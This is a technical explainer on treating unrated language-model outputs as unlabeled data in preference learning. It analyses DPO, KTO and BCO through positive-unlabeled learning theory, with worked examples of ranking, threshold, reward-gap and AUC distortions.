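# Treating unrated model outputs as unlabeled data in preference learning

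## What are unrated model outputs, and what can be done with them?

Preference learning is the stage of language-model training in which developers collect people's judgments of a model's responses (a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, a score) and adjust the model to produce more of what people liked. These judgments cover a small part of what a model writes. An *unrated output* is a response for which nobody recorded a judgment, whatever the reason.

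In a deployed product, almost every output is unrated. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's developers. The 372 developers in the sample produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Written praise is rare too. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that 1.25% of user messages in WildChat-1M, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, expressed praise or satisfaction.

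Anyone who trains on such logs has to decide how to interpret the unrated outputs. The decision matters because standard training objectives need bad examples as well as good ones, and the easiest way to supply bad examples is to use unrated outputs.

### How training uses preferences

The usual starting point is a comparison. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks one. Call the winner $a_w$ and the loser $a_l$. A *reward model* $r(x,a)$ is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. To connect numbers with choices, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

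$$\Pr(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a_1) - r(x,a_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one response scores 2 points higher than the other, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. Training then minimizes the loss

$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_w) - r(x,a_l)\big)\big],$$

which pushes the winner's score above the loser's.

This formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 1 and −1 fit a choice as well as scores of 101 and 99. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses in its account of reward models, a comparison loss therefore determines which response should score higher, but not whether either is good in absolute terms. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero separating bad responses from good ones.

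In the classic pipeline, reinforcement learning follows. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The developer adjusts it to earn high reward while a penalty, with strength $\beta$, keeps it close to a frozen starting copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

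KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has a known exact solution, and solving that solution for the reward gives

$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

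The term $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. What remains is the *implicit reward*, $r_\theta(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}$. It is positive when the policy has become more likely than the starting copy to write the response, and negative when it has become less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss:

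$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a_w) - r_\theta(x,a_l)\big)\big].$$

DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

Both losses need pairs. Users of a deployed assistant mostly see one answer at a time, and when they react at all they leave a single good-or-bad mark, known as *binary feedback*. Two methods train on such marks directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the shape of their loss from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) minimizes

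$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_a - v(x,a)\big], \qquad v(x,a) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if } a \text{ is desirable,}\\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta z_0 - r_\theta(x,a)\big) & \text{if } a \text{ is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's overall divergence from its starting copy. KTO estimates this divergence roughly from each training batch. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable responses count, and $\lambda_a$ is whichever of the two applies. KTO moves responses marked desirable above the reference point and responses marked undesirable below it.

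Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), from Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, uses an ordinary classification loss on a thumbs-up set $D^+$ and a thumbs-down set $D^-$:

$$L_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,a) - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[w(x)\log \sigma\big(-(r_\theta(x,a) - \delta)\big)\big].$$

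Here $\delta$ is the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of the two sets. The weight $w(x)$ corrects for differences between the prompts in the two sets. For example, if a model writes well but codes badly, its thumbs-down will be mostly on coding prompts. BCO trains the policy as a classifier whose score separates approved responses from disapproved ones.

The link to DPO is short enough to show. Write $u = r_\theta(x,a_w) - \delta$ and $v = \delta - r_\theta(x,a_l)$, so that $u+v$ is the reward difference in the DPO loss. Since

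$$(1+e^{-u})(1+e^{-v}) = 1 + e^{-(u+v)} + e^{-u} + e^{-v} > 1 + e^{-(u+v)},$$

taking logarithms shows that the classification loss on a winner and a loser is always larger than the DPO loss on the pair. Pushing the first down therefore holds the second down as well. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, treat KTO and BCO as closely related objectives that differ mainly in the reference point. There is one more difference that bears on wrong labels. KTO has no logarithm, so its gradient fades for a response whose implicit reward is far on the wrong side, and a mislabeled example of that sort loses much of its pull.

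All of these objectives treat some responses as bad ($a_l$ in the comparison losses, "undesirable" in KTO, $D^-$ in BCO), but none includes a check that those responses are actually bad.

### Why an output goes unrated

Some outputs go unrated because they are never shown to a user or sent to a judge. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the phone maker OPPO's Xiaobu Assistant, which suggests queries when a user opens it. A language model writes more suggestions than fit on the screen, and separate filtering and ranking systems choose the few that appear. The rest get no feedback, however good they are. This also happens when researchers build datasets. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 models answer each prompt, and most of the selection methods send only two of the answers to a judge, leaving 28 unrated.

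When a response is left out in this way, the omission reflects the selection method rather than a user's opinion, and it needs careful interpretation. One of Melikidze and colleagues' selection rules picks one response with a high predicted reward and another with a low one, since a wide gap makes a useful training pair. A response this rule leaves out is more likely to be middling than bad.

Other outputs reach a person who then does nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model the observed feedback as the product of two hidden variables, whether the user liked the response and whether the user was inclined to act, so a positive signal appears only when both are true. A user who gives no feedback may therefore have disliked the response, or may have found it useful and moved on. Shi and colleagues do not treat a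 displayed but unclicked suggestion as a reliable negative, because the user may have passed over it due to its position on the screen or a more attractive suggestion nearby.

Whether unrated responses are better or worse than average probably depends on what feedback the product records. If it records only approval, the unrated responses include a somewhat higher share of bad ones than the whole pool does, because some of the good ones have been rated. If users can also complain, the reverse may be true. Nam and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on the messages in their logs, and it marked about 7% of turns as negative in tone and about 1% as positive. They suggest that users have to correct a poor answer to get a better one, but gain nothing further from praising a good one. In a setting like that, a lack of feedback could be mild evidence of satisfaction.

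A response can also appear next to one that the user chose. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. A vote for one answer judges the other only by comparison, but KTO and BCO need to know whether each answer is good or bad in itself. B may be excellent even if the visitor votes for A. Only "both are bad" gives an absolute rating, and there is no "both are good" button. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which also draws on Arena votes, keeps "both bad" as a separate outcome and counts a tie as half a win for each side. An interface with only two buttons would record a choice between two poor answers the same way as a choice between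 two good ones. Voting on Arena is voluntary, so if a visitor leaves without voting, both answers go unrated.

Finally, a training program can generate outputs for its own use. It samples a response from the policy and pairs it with a reference text written by a person or a stronger "teacher" model. The reference is labeled as preferred and the sample as rejected, without anyone comparing the two. Jung and colleagues mention this use of a model's own completions among the existing ways to reduce the number of comparisons needed. Melikidze and colleagues include a similar method among their baselines. It pairs answers from two models of the same family, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and labels the larger model's answer as preferred, at no annotation cost.

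Such a pair is based on a belief about which source is better, not on evidence about the two texts. That belief will often be right when one model is about fifty times smaller than the other. It fails on easy prompts, where both models get the sum right but one correct answer is still labeled rejected. It also becomes less reliable as the policy improves, because its samples get closer to the references in quality.

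### True quality and recorded ratings

The same few symbols cover all of these cases. They come from *PU learning*, the study of how to train a classifier from positive and unlabeled examples, with no known negatives. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Each prompt-response pair has a true quality $y$, which is 1 if the response is good and 0 if it is bad, and a rating indicator $s$, which is 1 if someone recorded a positive rating and 0 otherwise. The training system has access only to $s$. A positive rating ($s=1$) implies a good response ($y=1$). If $s=0$, the response may be bad, or it may be a *hidden positive*, a good output that nobody rated.

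Two further quantities describe the pool. The *class prior* $\alpha = \Pr(y=1)$ is the share of good outputs in the pool from which the unlabeled data come. The *rating propensity* is the probability that a good output gets its positive rating:

$$e(x,a) = \Pr(s=1 \mid y=1, x, a).$$

It may differ from one response to another. Its average over the good outputs is the label frequency, $c$.

Take a pool of 1,000 responses, of which 400 are good, so that $\alpha = 0.4$. Suppose that one good response in five gets a rating, so that $c = 0.2$, and that every good response has the same chance (the assumption that the PU literature calls *selected completely at random*). The result is this:

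| | Rated | Unrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Bad | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Of the 920 unrated responses, 320 (35%) are good. A response in this pool has a 60% chance of being bad before we look at the ratings, and a 65% chance once we learn that it is unrated. A missing rating is therefore very weak evidence that a response in this pool is bad.

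Unlike this table, the developer's log shows only that 80 responses were rated and 920 were not. That determines only the product $\alpha c = 0.08$, not $\alpha$ or $c$ separately. A much worse model would produce the same log if its users rated good responses more often. If 100 responses were good and users rated four out of five of them, there would again be 80 rated and 920 unrated responses, but only 20 of the unrated ones, about 2%, would be good. Treating all unrated responses as bad would therefore mislabel about 2% of them in this case, compared with about a third in the original one. Telling the two cases apart takes either information from outside the log, such as a hand-checked sample, or an assumption about the data.

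The 40% and 35% figures are also easy to confuse. The class prior is the share of good responses in the pool that supplies the unlabeled examples. Bekker and Davis distinguish two scenarios. In the single-training-set scenario, a developer splits one log by rating, so the pool is all 1,000 responses and the prior is 0.40, while the share of good responses among the unlabeled ones alone is 0.35. In the case-control scenario, the approved responses come from one source, such as an archive of user favourites, and the unlabeled ones are a separate fresh sample, so the prior is the share of good responses in that sample. Using one of these numbers in a formula written for the other will produce the wrong amount of correction.

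The example assumes that nobody approves of a bad response, but Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible and subtly incorrect. In real logs, a set of 80 thumbs-up ratings would include a few such answers.

### Four treatments

The choice that assumes the least about the 920 unrated responses is to discard them and train only on the rated ones. Comparison-based training does this by default. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) object in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* that DPO and similar methods leave large numbers of unpaired responses unused. Discarding adds no false labels, and it seems hard to fault where there is truly no signal. Shi and colleagues, for example, discard any request for which the assistant displayed no suggestion. With positive-only feedback, however, discarding the unrated responses leaves BCO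 without a $D^-$. Training then has nothing to contrast with the 80 approved texts and comes close to plain imitation of them.

Counting unrated outputs as bad means setting $y$ equal to $s$. The 920 unrated outputs then serve as the undesirable examples in the loss, 600 of them correctly and 320 wrongly. The method needs no estimate of $\alpha$ and no change to existing code, which explains much of its appeal. It produces imbalanced data, but KTO can compensate by weighting desirable and undesirable examples differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With 80 against 920 and $\lambda_U = 1$, that puts $\lambda_D$ between 11.5 and about 17. The weights balance the two classes but do not correct the 320 wrong labels.

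The same step can go unnoticed when data is converted from one format to another. To run KTO on comparison data, Ethayarajh and colleagues mark every winner as desirable and every loser as undesirable, which they call "a naive assumption" made for simplicity. Shi and colleagues label the whole generated set of suggestions rather than each suggestion. They mark the set as desirable if the user clicked any displayed suggestion and undesirable if the user clicked none. This avoids a false claim about each suggestion, but training still lowers the probability of the full text of an unclicked set, even if it contains a good suggestion.

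Treating the 920 as *unlabeled* keeps them in training and lets the developer claim that, say, 40% of the pool is good without saying which responses are good. The training loss first treats every unrated response as bad, then subtracts the part of the resulting loss expected to come from good responses. It estimates that part from the 80 known good ones. The method depends on $\alpha$, the share of good responses in the pool, which someone has to supply or estimate, and on an assumption about which good responses get ratings.

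Wang and colleagues apply this idea to unrated responses, and others have applied it to related problems with the same structure. Radiologists leave real findings out of their reports when the scan was for some other purpose. Ordinary training would teach a model that omitting these findings is correct, so Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, treat an unmentioned finding as unlabeled. Ma and colleagues adapt a model to one person by contrasting that person's writing with other people's. Other people's texts are not bad and have much in common with the target user's, so the method treats them as a mixture and subtracts the shared part.

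The remaining treatment is to *pseudo-label* the outputs by having a model assign the missing judgments. Lee and colleagues train a reward function on a small set of human comparisons, then choose the cut-off score that misclassifies the fewest known winners and losers. Unpaired responses above the cut-off count as winners and those below it as losers. The cut-off supplies the zero point that comparison data lack. When a request drew no comment from the user, Jin and colleagues sample 64 new responses to it, score each with a reward model that also receives a summary of the user's past preferences, and use the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as a training pair.

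A pseudo-label marks a particular response as good or bad, whereas treating responses as unlabeled only assumes what proportion of them are good. If the scoring model is accurate, pseudo-labels could identify most of the 320 hidden positives individually. If it is wrong, its mistakes follow a pattern. For example, a scoring model biased against short answers will mark good short ones as bad, and the policy will then train on that bias as though it were user feedback. Lee and colleagues raise this concern about language models that annotate their own training data, since an imperfectly aligned model can propagate its own biases. Their method starts from human comparisons and adds pseudo-labeled data gradually, which should reduce the danger, but the cut-off can be no more reliable than the scores it is applied to.

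## What goes wrong when unrated outputs are counted as bad?

Counting unrated outputs as bad mislabels the 320 hidden positives in the 1,000-response example. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the resulting scores. If the developer only needs to rank the responses, the order can still be correct even when a third of the "bad" labels are wrong. The errors matter more if the developer needs a cut-off or the size of the gap between two scores, because the false labels change both.

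### Why the ranking can survive

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell rated responses from unrated ones. With enough data, a flexible classifier's output approaches $g(x,a) = \Pr(s=1 \mid x,a)$, the chance that the response has a recorded approval. The developer wants to know $q(x,a) = \Pr(y=1 \mid x,a)$, the chance that the response is good. That chance is rarely exactly 0 or 1, because people disagree about the same answer.

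Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, connected the two quantities with a short proof. Only good responses receive approvals, so

$$g(x,a) = \Pr(y=1, s=1 \mid x,a) = \Pr(y=1 \mid x,a)\,\Pr(s=1 \mid y=1, x,a).$$

The last factor is the rating propensity, which equals the label frequency $c$ for every response if ratings are selected completely at random (SCAR). Therefore

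$$g(x,a) = c\, q(x,a).$$

Multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change their order, so a classifier trained on wrong labels still ranks responses correctly. Elkan and Noto illustrated this with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points from two overlapping clouds. They labeled a fifth of the positives and counted everything else as negative. After they divided the classifier's output by an estimate of $c$, the fraction of positives that are labeled, its boundary was close to the one learned from full labels wherever both classes were dense.

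For some purposes, a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. In best-of-N selection, a system samples $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. The proofs in *Whether or Where?* (2026) use only the ranking of the scores, so any strictly increasing distortion leaves the selected response the same.

### Cut-offs and error rates

The lemma also implies that $g$ never exceeds $c$. With $c = 0.2$, a response that everybody would call good scores 0.2, because four out of five such responses are unrated in the training data. A developer who keeps the usual cut-off of 0.5 will therefore reject every response. The correct cut-off is $0.5c$, or 0.10 here, so the developer needs to know $c$ to find it.

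The same problem affects the choice between models. Suppose a useful classifier misses 10% of good responses and passes 20% of bad ones. Among the 1,000 responses, it rejects 40 good ones and passes 120 bad ones, for a true error of 0.16. Measured against the log, it misses 8 of the 80 rated responses and passes 408 of the 920 unrated ones. Its apparent error is therefore 0.416, even though 288 of those 408 responses are good and it judged them correctly. A classifier that calls everything bad has an apparent error of only 0.08, so it would be chosen over the useful one.

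| | True error | Apparent error | True balanced error | Apparent balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful classifier | 0.16 | 0.416 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Call everything bad | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Anyone who selects the model with the lowest apparent error would choose the useless one.

The last two columns show a way out. Balanced error is the average of the miss rate on positives and the pass rate on negatives, and it still favors the useful classifier when the log supplies the labels. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that this holds in general. Write $h$ for the share of hidden positives among the unrated responses, which in a single log is

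$$h = \frac{\alpha(1-c)}{1-\alpha c} = \frac{0.32}{0.92} \approx 0.35.$$

The apparent balanced error is then $(1-h)$ times the true balanced error plus $h/2$, so the same classifier minimizes both. Few measures have this property. *Fast Nonparametric Estimation of Class Proportions in the Positive-Unlabeled Classification Setting* (Zeiberg, Jain and Radivojac, 2020) identifies the Matthews correlation, another summary of a classifier's hits and misses, as one that does. A developer must first estimate the class prior to use the ordinary error rate or the F1 score.

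The best cut-off for balanced error is the share of rated responses, which is 0.08 in the example. Since $g = 0.2q$, this cut-off passes every response whose chance of being good is above 0.4, the pool average. The developer can find it without knowing $c$, but it only separates better-than-average responses from worse-than-average ones, so a response that passes may still be more likely bad than good.

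This has a direct consequence for KTO. Hold its reference point fixed and let $u$ be a response's implicit reward above that point. If unrated responses count as undesirable, the expected value of the response is

$$\lambda_D\, g\,\sigma(u) + \lambda_U (1-g)\,\sigma(-u).$$

Because $\sigma(-u) = 1 - \sigma(u)$, this increases with $u$ only if $g > \lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. With equal weights the condition is $g > 0.5$, which no response can meet when $c = 0.2$. KTO would then lower the probability of every kind of response in the log, including the best, and the lost probability would have to go to text outside the log. Under SCAR, Ethayarajh and colleagues' recommended weights prevent this by moving the threshold to a sensible level. With $\lambda_D = 11.5$ the threshold is $g = 0.08$, or $q = 0.4$, and with $\lambda_D$ at the top of their range it is about $q = 0.27$.

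### Reward gaps

A reward model used for reinforcement learning has to get the gaps between scores right as well as their order. Suppose three responses to one prompt have true probabilities of being good of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. In log-odds, the natural scale for a classifier's score, both gaps are 2.20. Counting unrated outputs as bad lowers the probabilities to 0.18, 0.10 and 0.02, and the gaps become 0.68 and 1.69.

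| True probability of being good | Log-odds | Learned probability of a rating | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.18 | −1.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.02 | −3.89 |

The shrinkage is strongest among the best responses. A small change in the true log-odds is multiplied by $(1-q)/(1-cq)$, which leaves 92% of it at $q = 0.1$ but only 12% at $q = 0.9$. The learned reward still separates poor responses from mediocre ones, but it separates good responses from excellent ones much less clearly.

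The penalty for leaving the starting policy turns these gaps into probabilities. The exact solution of the penalized objective is

$$\pi^*(a\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

If the three responses are equally likely at the start and $\beta = 1$, the true log-odds give a policy that writes the best response 89% of the time, and its average response has an 85% chance of being good. With the learned log-odds, the policy writes the best response 63% of the time, and the average chance falls to 73%. Both policies beat the starting average of 50%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever a reward orders responses as the true reward does, the optimal penalized policy earns more true reward than the starting policy.

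A smaller $\beta$ hides much of the damage. At $\beta = 0.1$, both policies put over 99% of their probability on the best of the three responses. But the same $\beta$ applies to every prompt, and the distortion varies between prompts. Suppose two responses have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 on an easy prompt, and 0.20 and 0.05 on a hard one. The true gap is 1.56 in both cases, but the learned gap is 0.21 on the easy prompt and 1.42 on the hard one. A $\beta$ that suits one prompt will be too high or too low for the other, and the policy will learn least on prompts where the model already does well.

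Whether that is a loss is debatable. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compress high rewards on purpose in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They center the reward and take the logarithm of its sigmoid, so that training gains little from improving a response that is already good. They report substantial improvements over untransformed rewards, and argue that the method makes training less likely to neglect some prompts or exploit errors in the reward model. When $c$ is small, the log-odds of $cq$ are close to $\log c + \log q$, and $\log q$ is the log-sigmoid of the true log-odds. Counting unrated outputs as bad therefore applies a similar compression by accident, but without the centering.

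The distortion also disappears if the developer uses the predicted probability as the reward. The values 0.18, 0.10 and 0.02 are equally spaced, like the true ones, but five times closer together. This has the same effect as making the penalty five times as strong, so dividing $\beta$ by five cancels it exactly. Leaving the scale uncorrected would slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that even a reward model with a perfect ranking can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's likely responses nearly equal rewards. Shrinking rewards by a factor of five cuts their variance by a factor of 25, although the usual practice of normalizing rewards removes a pure change of scale. A more general remedy is to replace each score with its rank among the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, as in the calibrated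 reward of *InfAlign* (2024), because a distortion that preserves the scores' order leaves their ranks unchanged.

This qualifies the claim in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) that a reward model only needs to preserve the ranking of the true reward. Preserving the ranking is enough for best-of-N selection and for some improvement under a penalty, but the size of that improvement depends on the gaps between rewards.

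### Pairs of rated and unrated responses

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by training on comparisons, with a rated response as the winner and an unrated response to the same prompt as the loser. In the limit of unlimited data, this gives exactly the same reward gaps. When winners and losers are independent draws from two distributions, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of their densities, plus a constant for each prompt. The density of a response among the rated ones is proportional to $g$ times its density in the pool, and among the unrated ones to $1-g$ times. The pool density cancels, which leaves

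$$r(x,a) = \log\frac{g(x,a)}{1-g(x,a)} + \text{constant}(x).$$

These are again the classifier's log-odds, with gaps of 0.68 and 1.69, and the order is preserved for the same reason as before. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) has a similar result for pairs that compare the best of $N$ samples with an independent draw. The learned reward still preserves the true ranking, even though the independent draw may be excellent.

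With limited data, hidden positives also add noise. In about 35% of the pairs from the example, both responses are good. If quality varies among good responses, the unrated one will be better in roughly half of these pairs, so about 17% of all pairs will have the wrong preference label. Nishimori and colleagues tested a similar amount of noise by flipping 20% of preference labels at random. On a toy task with 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, the accuracy of a reward model with the standard logistic loss fell from 89.8% to 73.9%. The drop was much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter language model trained with DPO, whose win rate against reference answers on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data fell from 84.5% to 81.8%. Random flips are probably more harmful than hidden positives, since they can make a terrible response the winner, whereas a hidden positive loses to another good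 response.

The noise also lowers the measured accuracy of a reward model. A common measure is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen good response scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Suppose a developer computes it with rated responses as the good set and unrated responses as the bad set. With probability $1-h$ the unrated response really is bad, and the model orders the pair correctly with probability AUC. With probability $h$ it is a hidden positive. Under SCAR it then comes from the same distribution as the rated response, so each is equally likely to score higher. Adding the two cases gives

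$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-h)\,\text{AUC} + \frac{h}{2}.$$

With $h = 0.35$, a perfect reward model has a measured AUC of about 0.83, and one with a true AUC of 0.90 has a measured AUC of 0.76. Reading 0.76 as mediocre would be a mistake, but the measure still ranks models correctly, since a higher true AUC always gives a higher measured one. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends measured AUC for selecting models when no confirmed negatives exist. It works whether the unlabeled responses come from the same log or a separate sample, and it does not require the class prior. However, measured differences between models are only $1-h$ times the true differences, so detecting them takes more test data.

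Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, invert the formula to recover the true AUC from an estimate of $h$. They also allow for mistaken approvals. If 5% of the rated responses are actually bad, a perfect model's measured AUC is about 0.80 instead of 0.83, and the ranking of models stays the same. This result assumes that the mistakenly approved responses are typical of bad responses. The plausible but subtly wrong answers that users approve are unlikely to be typical, and a model that has learned to favor them would get a higher measured AUC.

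### The shape of the loss

Training rarely minimizes ranking or classification errors directly, because a count of errors has no useful gradient. It minimizes a smooth or piecewise-linear substitute, and the choice of substitute can introduce a bias of its own. du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed this for a weighted form of counting unrated as bad. They take the unlabeled responses from the whole pool. Let $R_1$ be the share of good responses that a classifier misses and $R_X$ the share of the pool that it passes. Then the true error is

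$$R = 2\alpha R_1 + R_X - \alpha.$$

For the useful classifier above, this gives $0.08 + 0.48 - 0.40 = 0.16$, which is its true error. A developer who knows $\alpha$ can therefore treat the whole pool as bad, weight the approved responses by $2\alpha$, and still minimize the true error.

Now replace the count of errors by a loss $\ell(z)$ on the score $z$, where $\ell(z)$ is the cost when the label is "good" and $\ell(-z)$ the cost when it is "bad". Good responses appear in both sets, so together they contribute the average of

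$$2\alpha\,\ell(z) + \alpha\,\ell(-z) = \alpha\,\ell(z) + \alpha\,[\ell(z) + \ell(-z)].$$

With fully labeled data, the training objective would contain only the first term on the right, so the bracketed term is a superfluous penalty. It does no harm if $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is constant, in which case the loss is called *symmetric*. For the hinge loss of support vector machines and the logistic loss of DPO and BCO, which are both convex, the bracketed term grows as scores move far from zero, so training holds down the scores of clearly good responses.

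The effect grows with the class prior, which is the share of positives in the unlabeled pool. When du Plessis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a handwritten 0 from a 3 with 80% of the pool positive, the error rate was 4.1% with a symmetric loss and 16.5% with the hinge loss. At 90%, the hinge-loss classifier classified every example as positive. At 40%, the gap was narrower, and the hinge loss did slightly better for some pairs of digits. A strong language model resembles the high-prior cases because most of its answers are good.

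These were simple linear classifiers, though, and the bias appears because they have to compromise between responses. If a model can give every response its own score, either loss puts the boundary at $q = 0.5$ once the weights are right, because the penalty changes the size of the scores but not their sign. Language models are far more flexible than linear classifiers, but their responses share parameters and training usually makes only a few passes over the data, so they probably fall somewhere between the two cases.

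Symmetric losses also have drawbacks. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), a non-negative symmetric loss cannot be convex, which makes it harder to optimize, and its minimizer does not give the class probabilities. Such a loss can still be useful for ranking. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) shows that a symmetric loss can maximize AUC from positive and unlabeled data without an estimate of the class prior. With 20% of labels flipped, Nishimori and colleagues obtained a win rate of 84.4% with a sigmoid loss, compared with 81.8% for DPO. KTO uses the same sigmoid shape, and its loss is symmetric when the weights are equal.

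### When some good responses are more likely to be rated

Everything so far has relied on SCAR. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) argues that real data often violate it. For example, a medical record lists a disease only if the patient saw a doctor, which depends on how severe the symptoms were and on the patient's social and economic position. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, *selected at random* (SAR), under which the propensity may vary with observed features of the example.

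Elkan and Noto's proof still works up to its last step, where the propensity no longer reduces to a constant:

$$g(x,a) = e(x,a)\,q(x,a).$$

Suppose a terse bug fix has an 80% chance of being good, but users approve only one good terse fix in ten. A friendlier and less reliable explanation has a 40% chance of being good, and users approve three in ten of the good ones. The classifier gives the first $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ and the second $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$, so it ranks the worse response higher. In general, the order of a better response $a$ and a worse response $b$ reverses when

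$$\frac{e(x,b)}{e(x,a)} > \frac{q(x,a)}{q(x,b)}.$$

Here the ratio of propensities is 3 and the ratio of qualities is 2.

This is worse than any of the harms under SCAR. More data makes the wrong order more certain, and a policy trained on the reward will move towards the friendlier, less reliable answers. Pairing does not help, since the comparison loss recovers the log-odds of the same $g$. The AUC formula also fails because rated responses are no longer a random sample of good ones, so a model can raise its measured AUC by learning which good responses users tend to rate.

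Responses can still be ranked correctly when propensities differ. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) found no general guarantee for ranking when labels go missing at different rates, but proved that the order stays correct under certain links between the missing labels and true quality. With positive-only feedback, for example, the order stays correct if users are at least as likely to rate a better response as a worse one, because $e \times q$ is then higher for the better response. Propensity can also fall as quality rises, provided that it falls by a smaller factor. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019) learn a score that keeps the true order under mild assumptions about the bias.

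In a second favorable case, specific to language models, the propensity depends on the prompt alone. For example, users may rate answers to homework questions more often than answers to debugging requests. Then $g(x,a) = e(x)\,q(x,a)$, so all responses to one prompt share the factor $e(x)$ and keep their order, although comparisons between prompts are wrong. Best-of-N selection, DPO and the penalized objective all choose among responses to the same prompt, so these errors do not affect the order they rely on.

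Counting unrated outputs as bad does more harm in methods that apply one threshold to all prompts. In the KTO example with $\lambda_D = 11.5$, a response needs $g > 0.08$ to gain probability. On prompts where users rate only one good response in twenty, even a perfect response has only $g = 0.05$, so KTO lowers the probability of every response to those prompts. BCO's prompt weight $w(x)$ addresses this kind of imbalance.

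### When the simple method is harmless in theory

If users rate nearly every good response, $c$ is close to 1, $g$ is close to $q$, and the distortions above are small. The second pool in the previous section, where users rated 80 of the 100 good responses, is close to this case. The useful classifier has a true error of 0.19 on that pool and an apparent error of 0.206.

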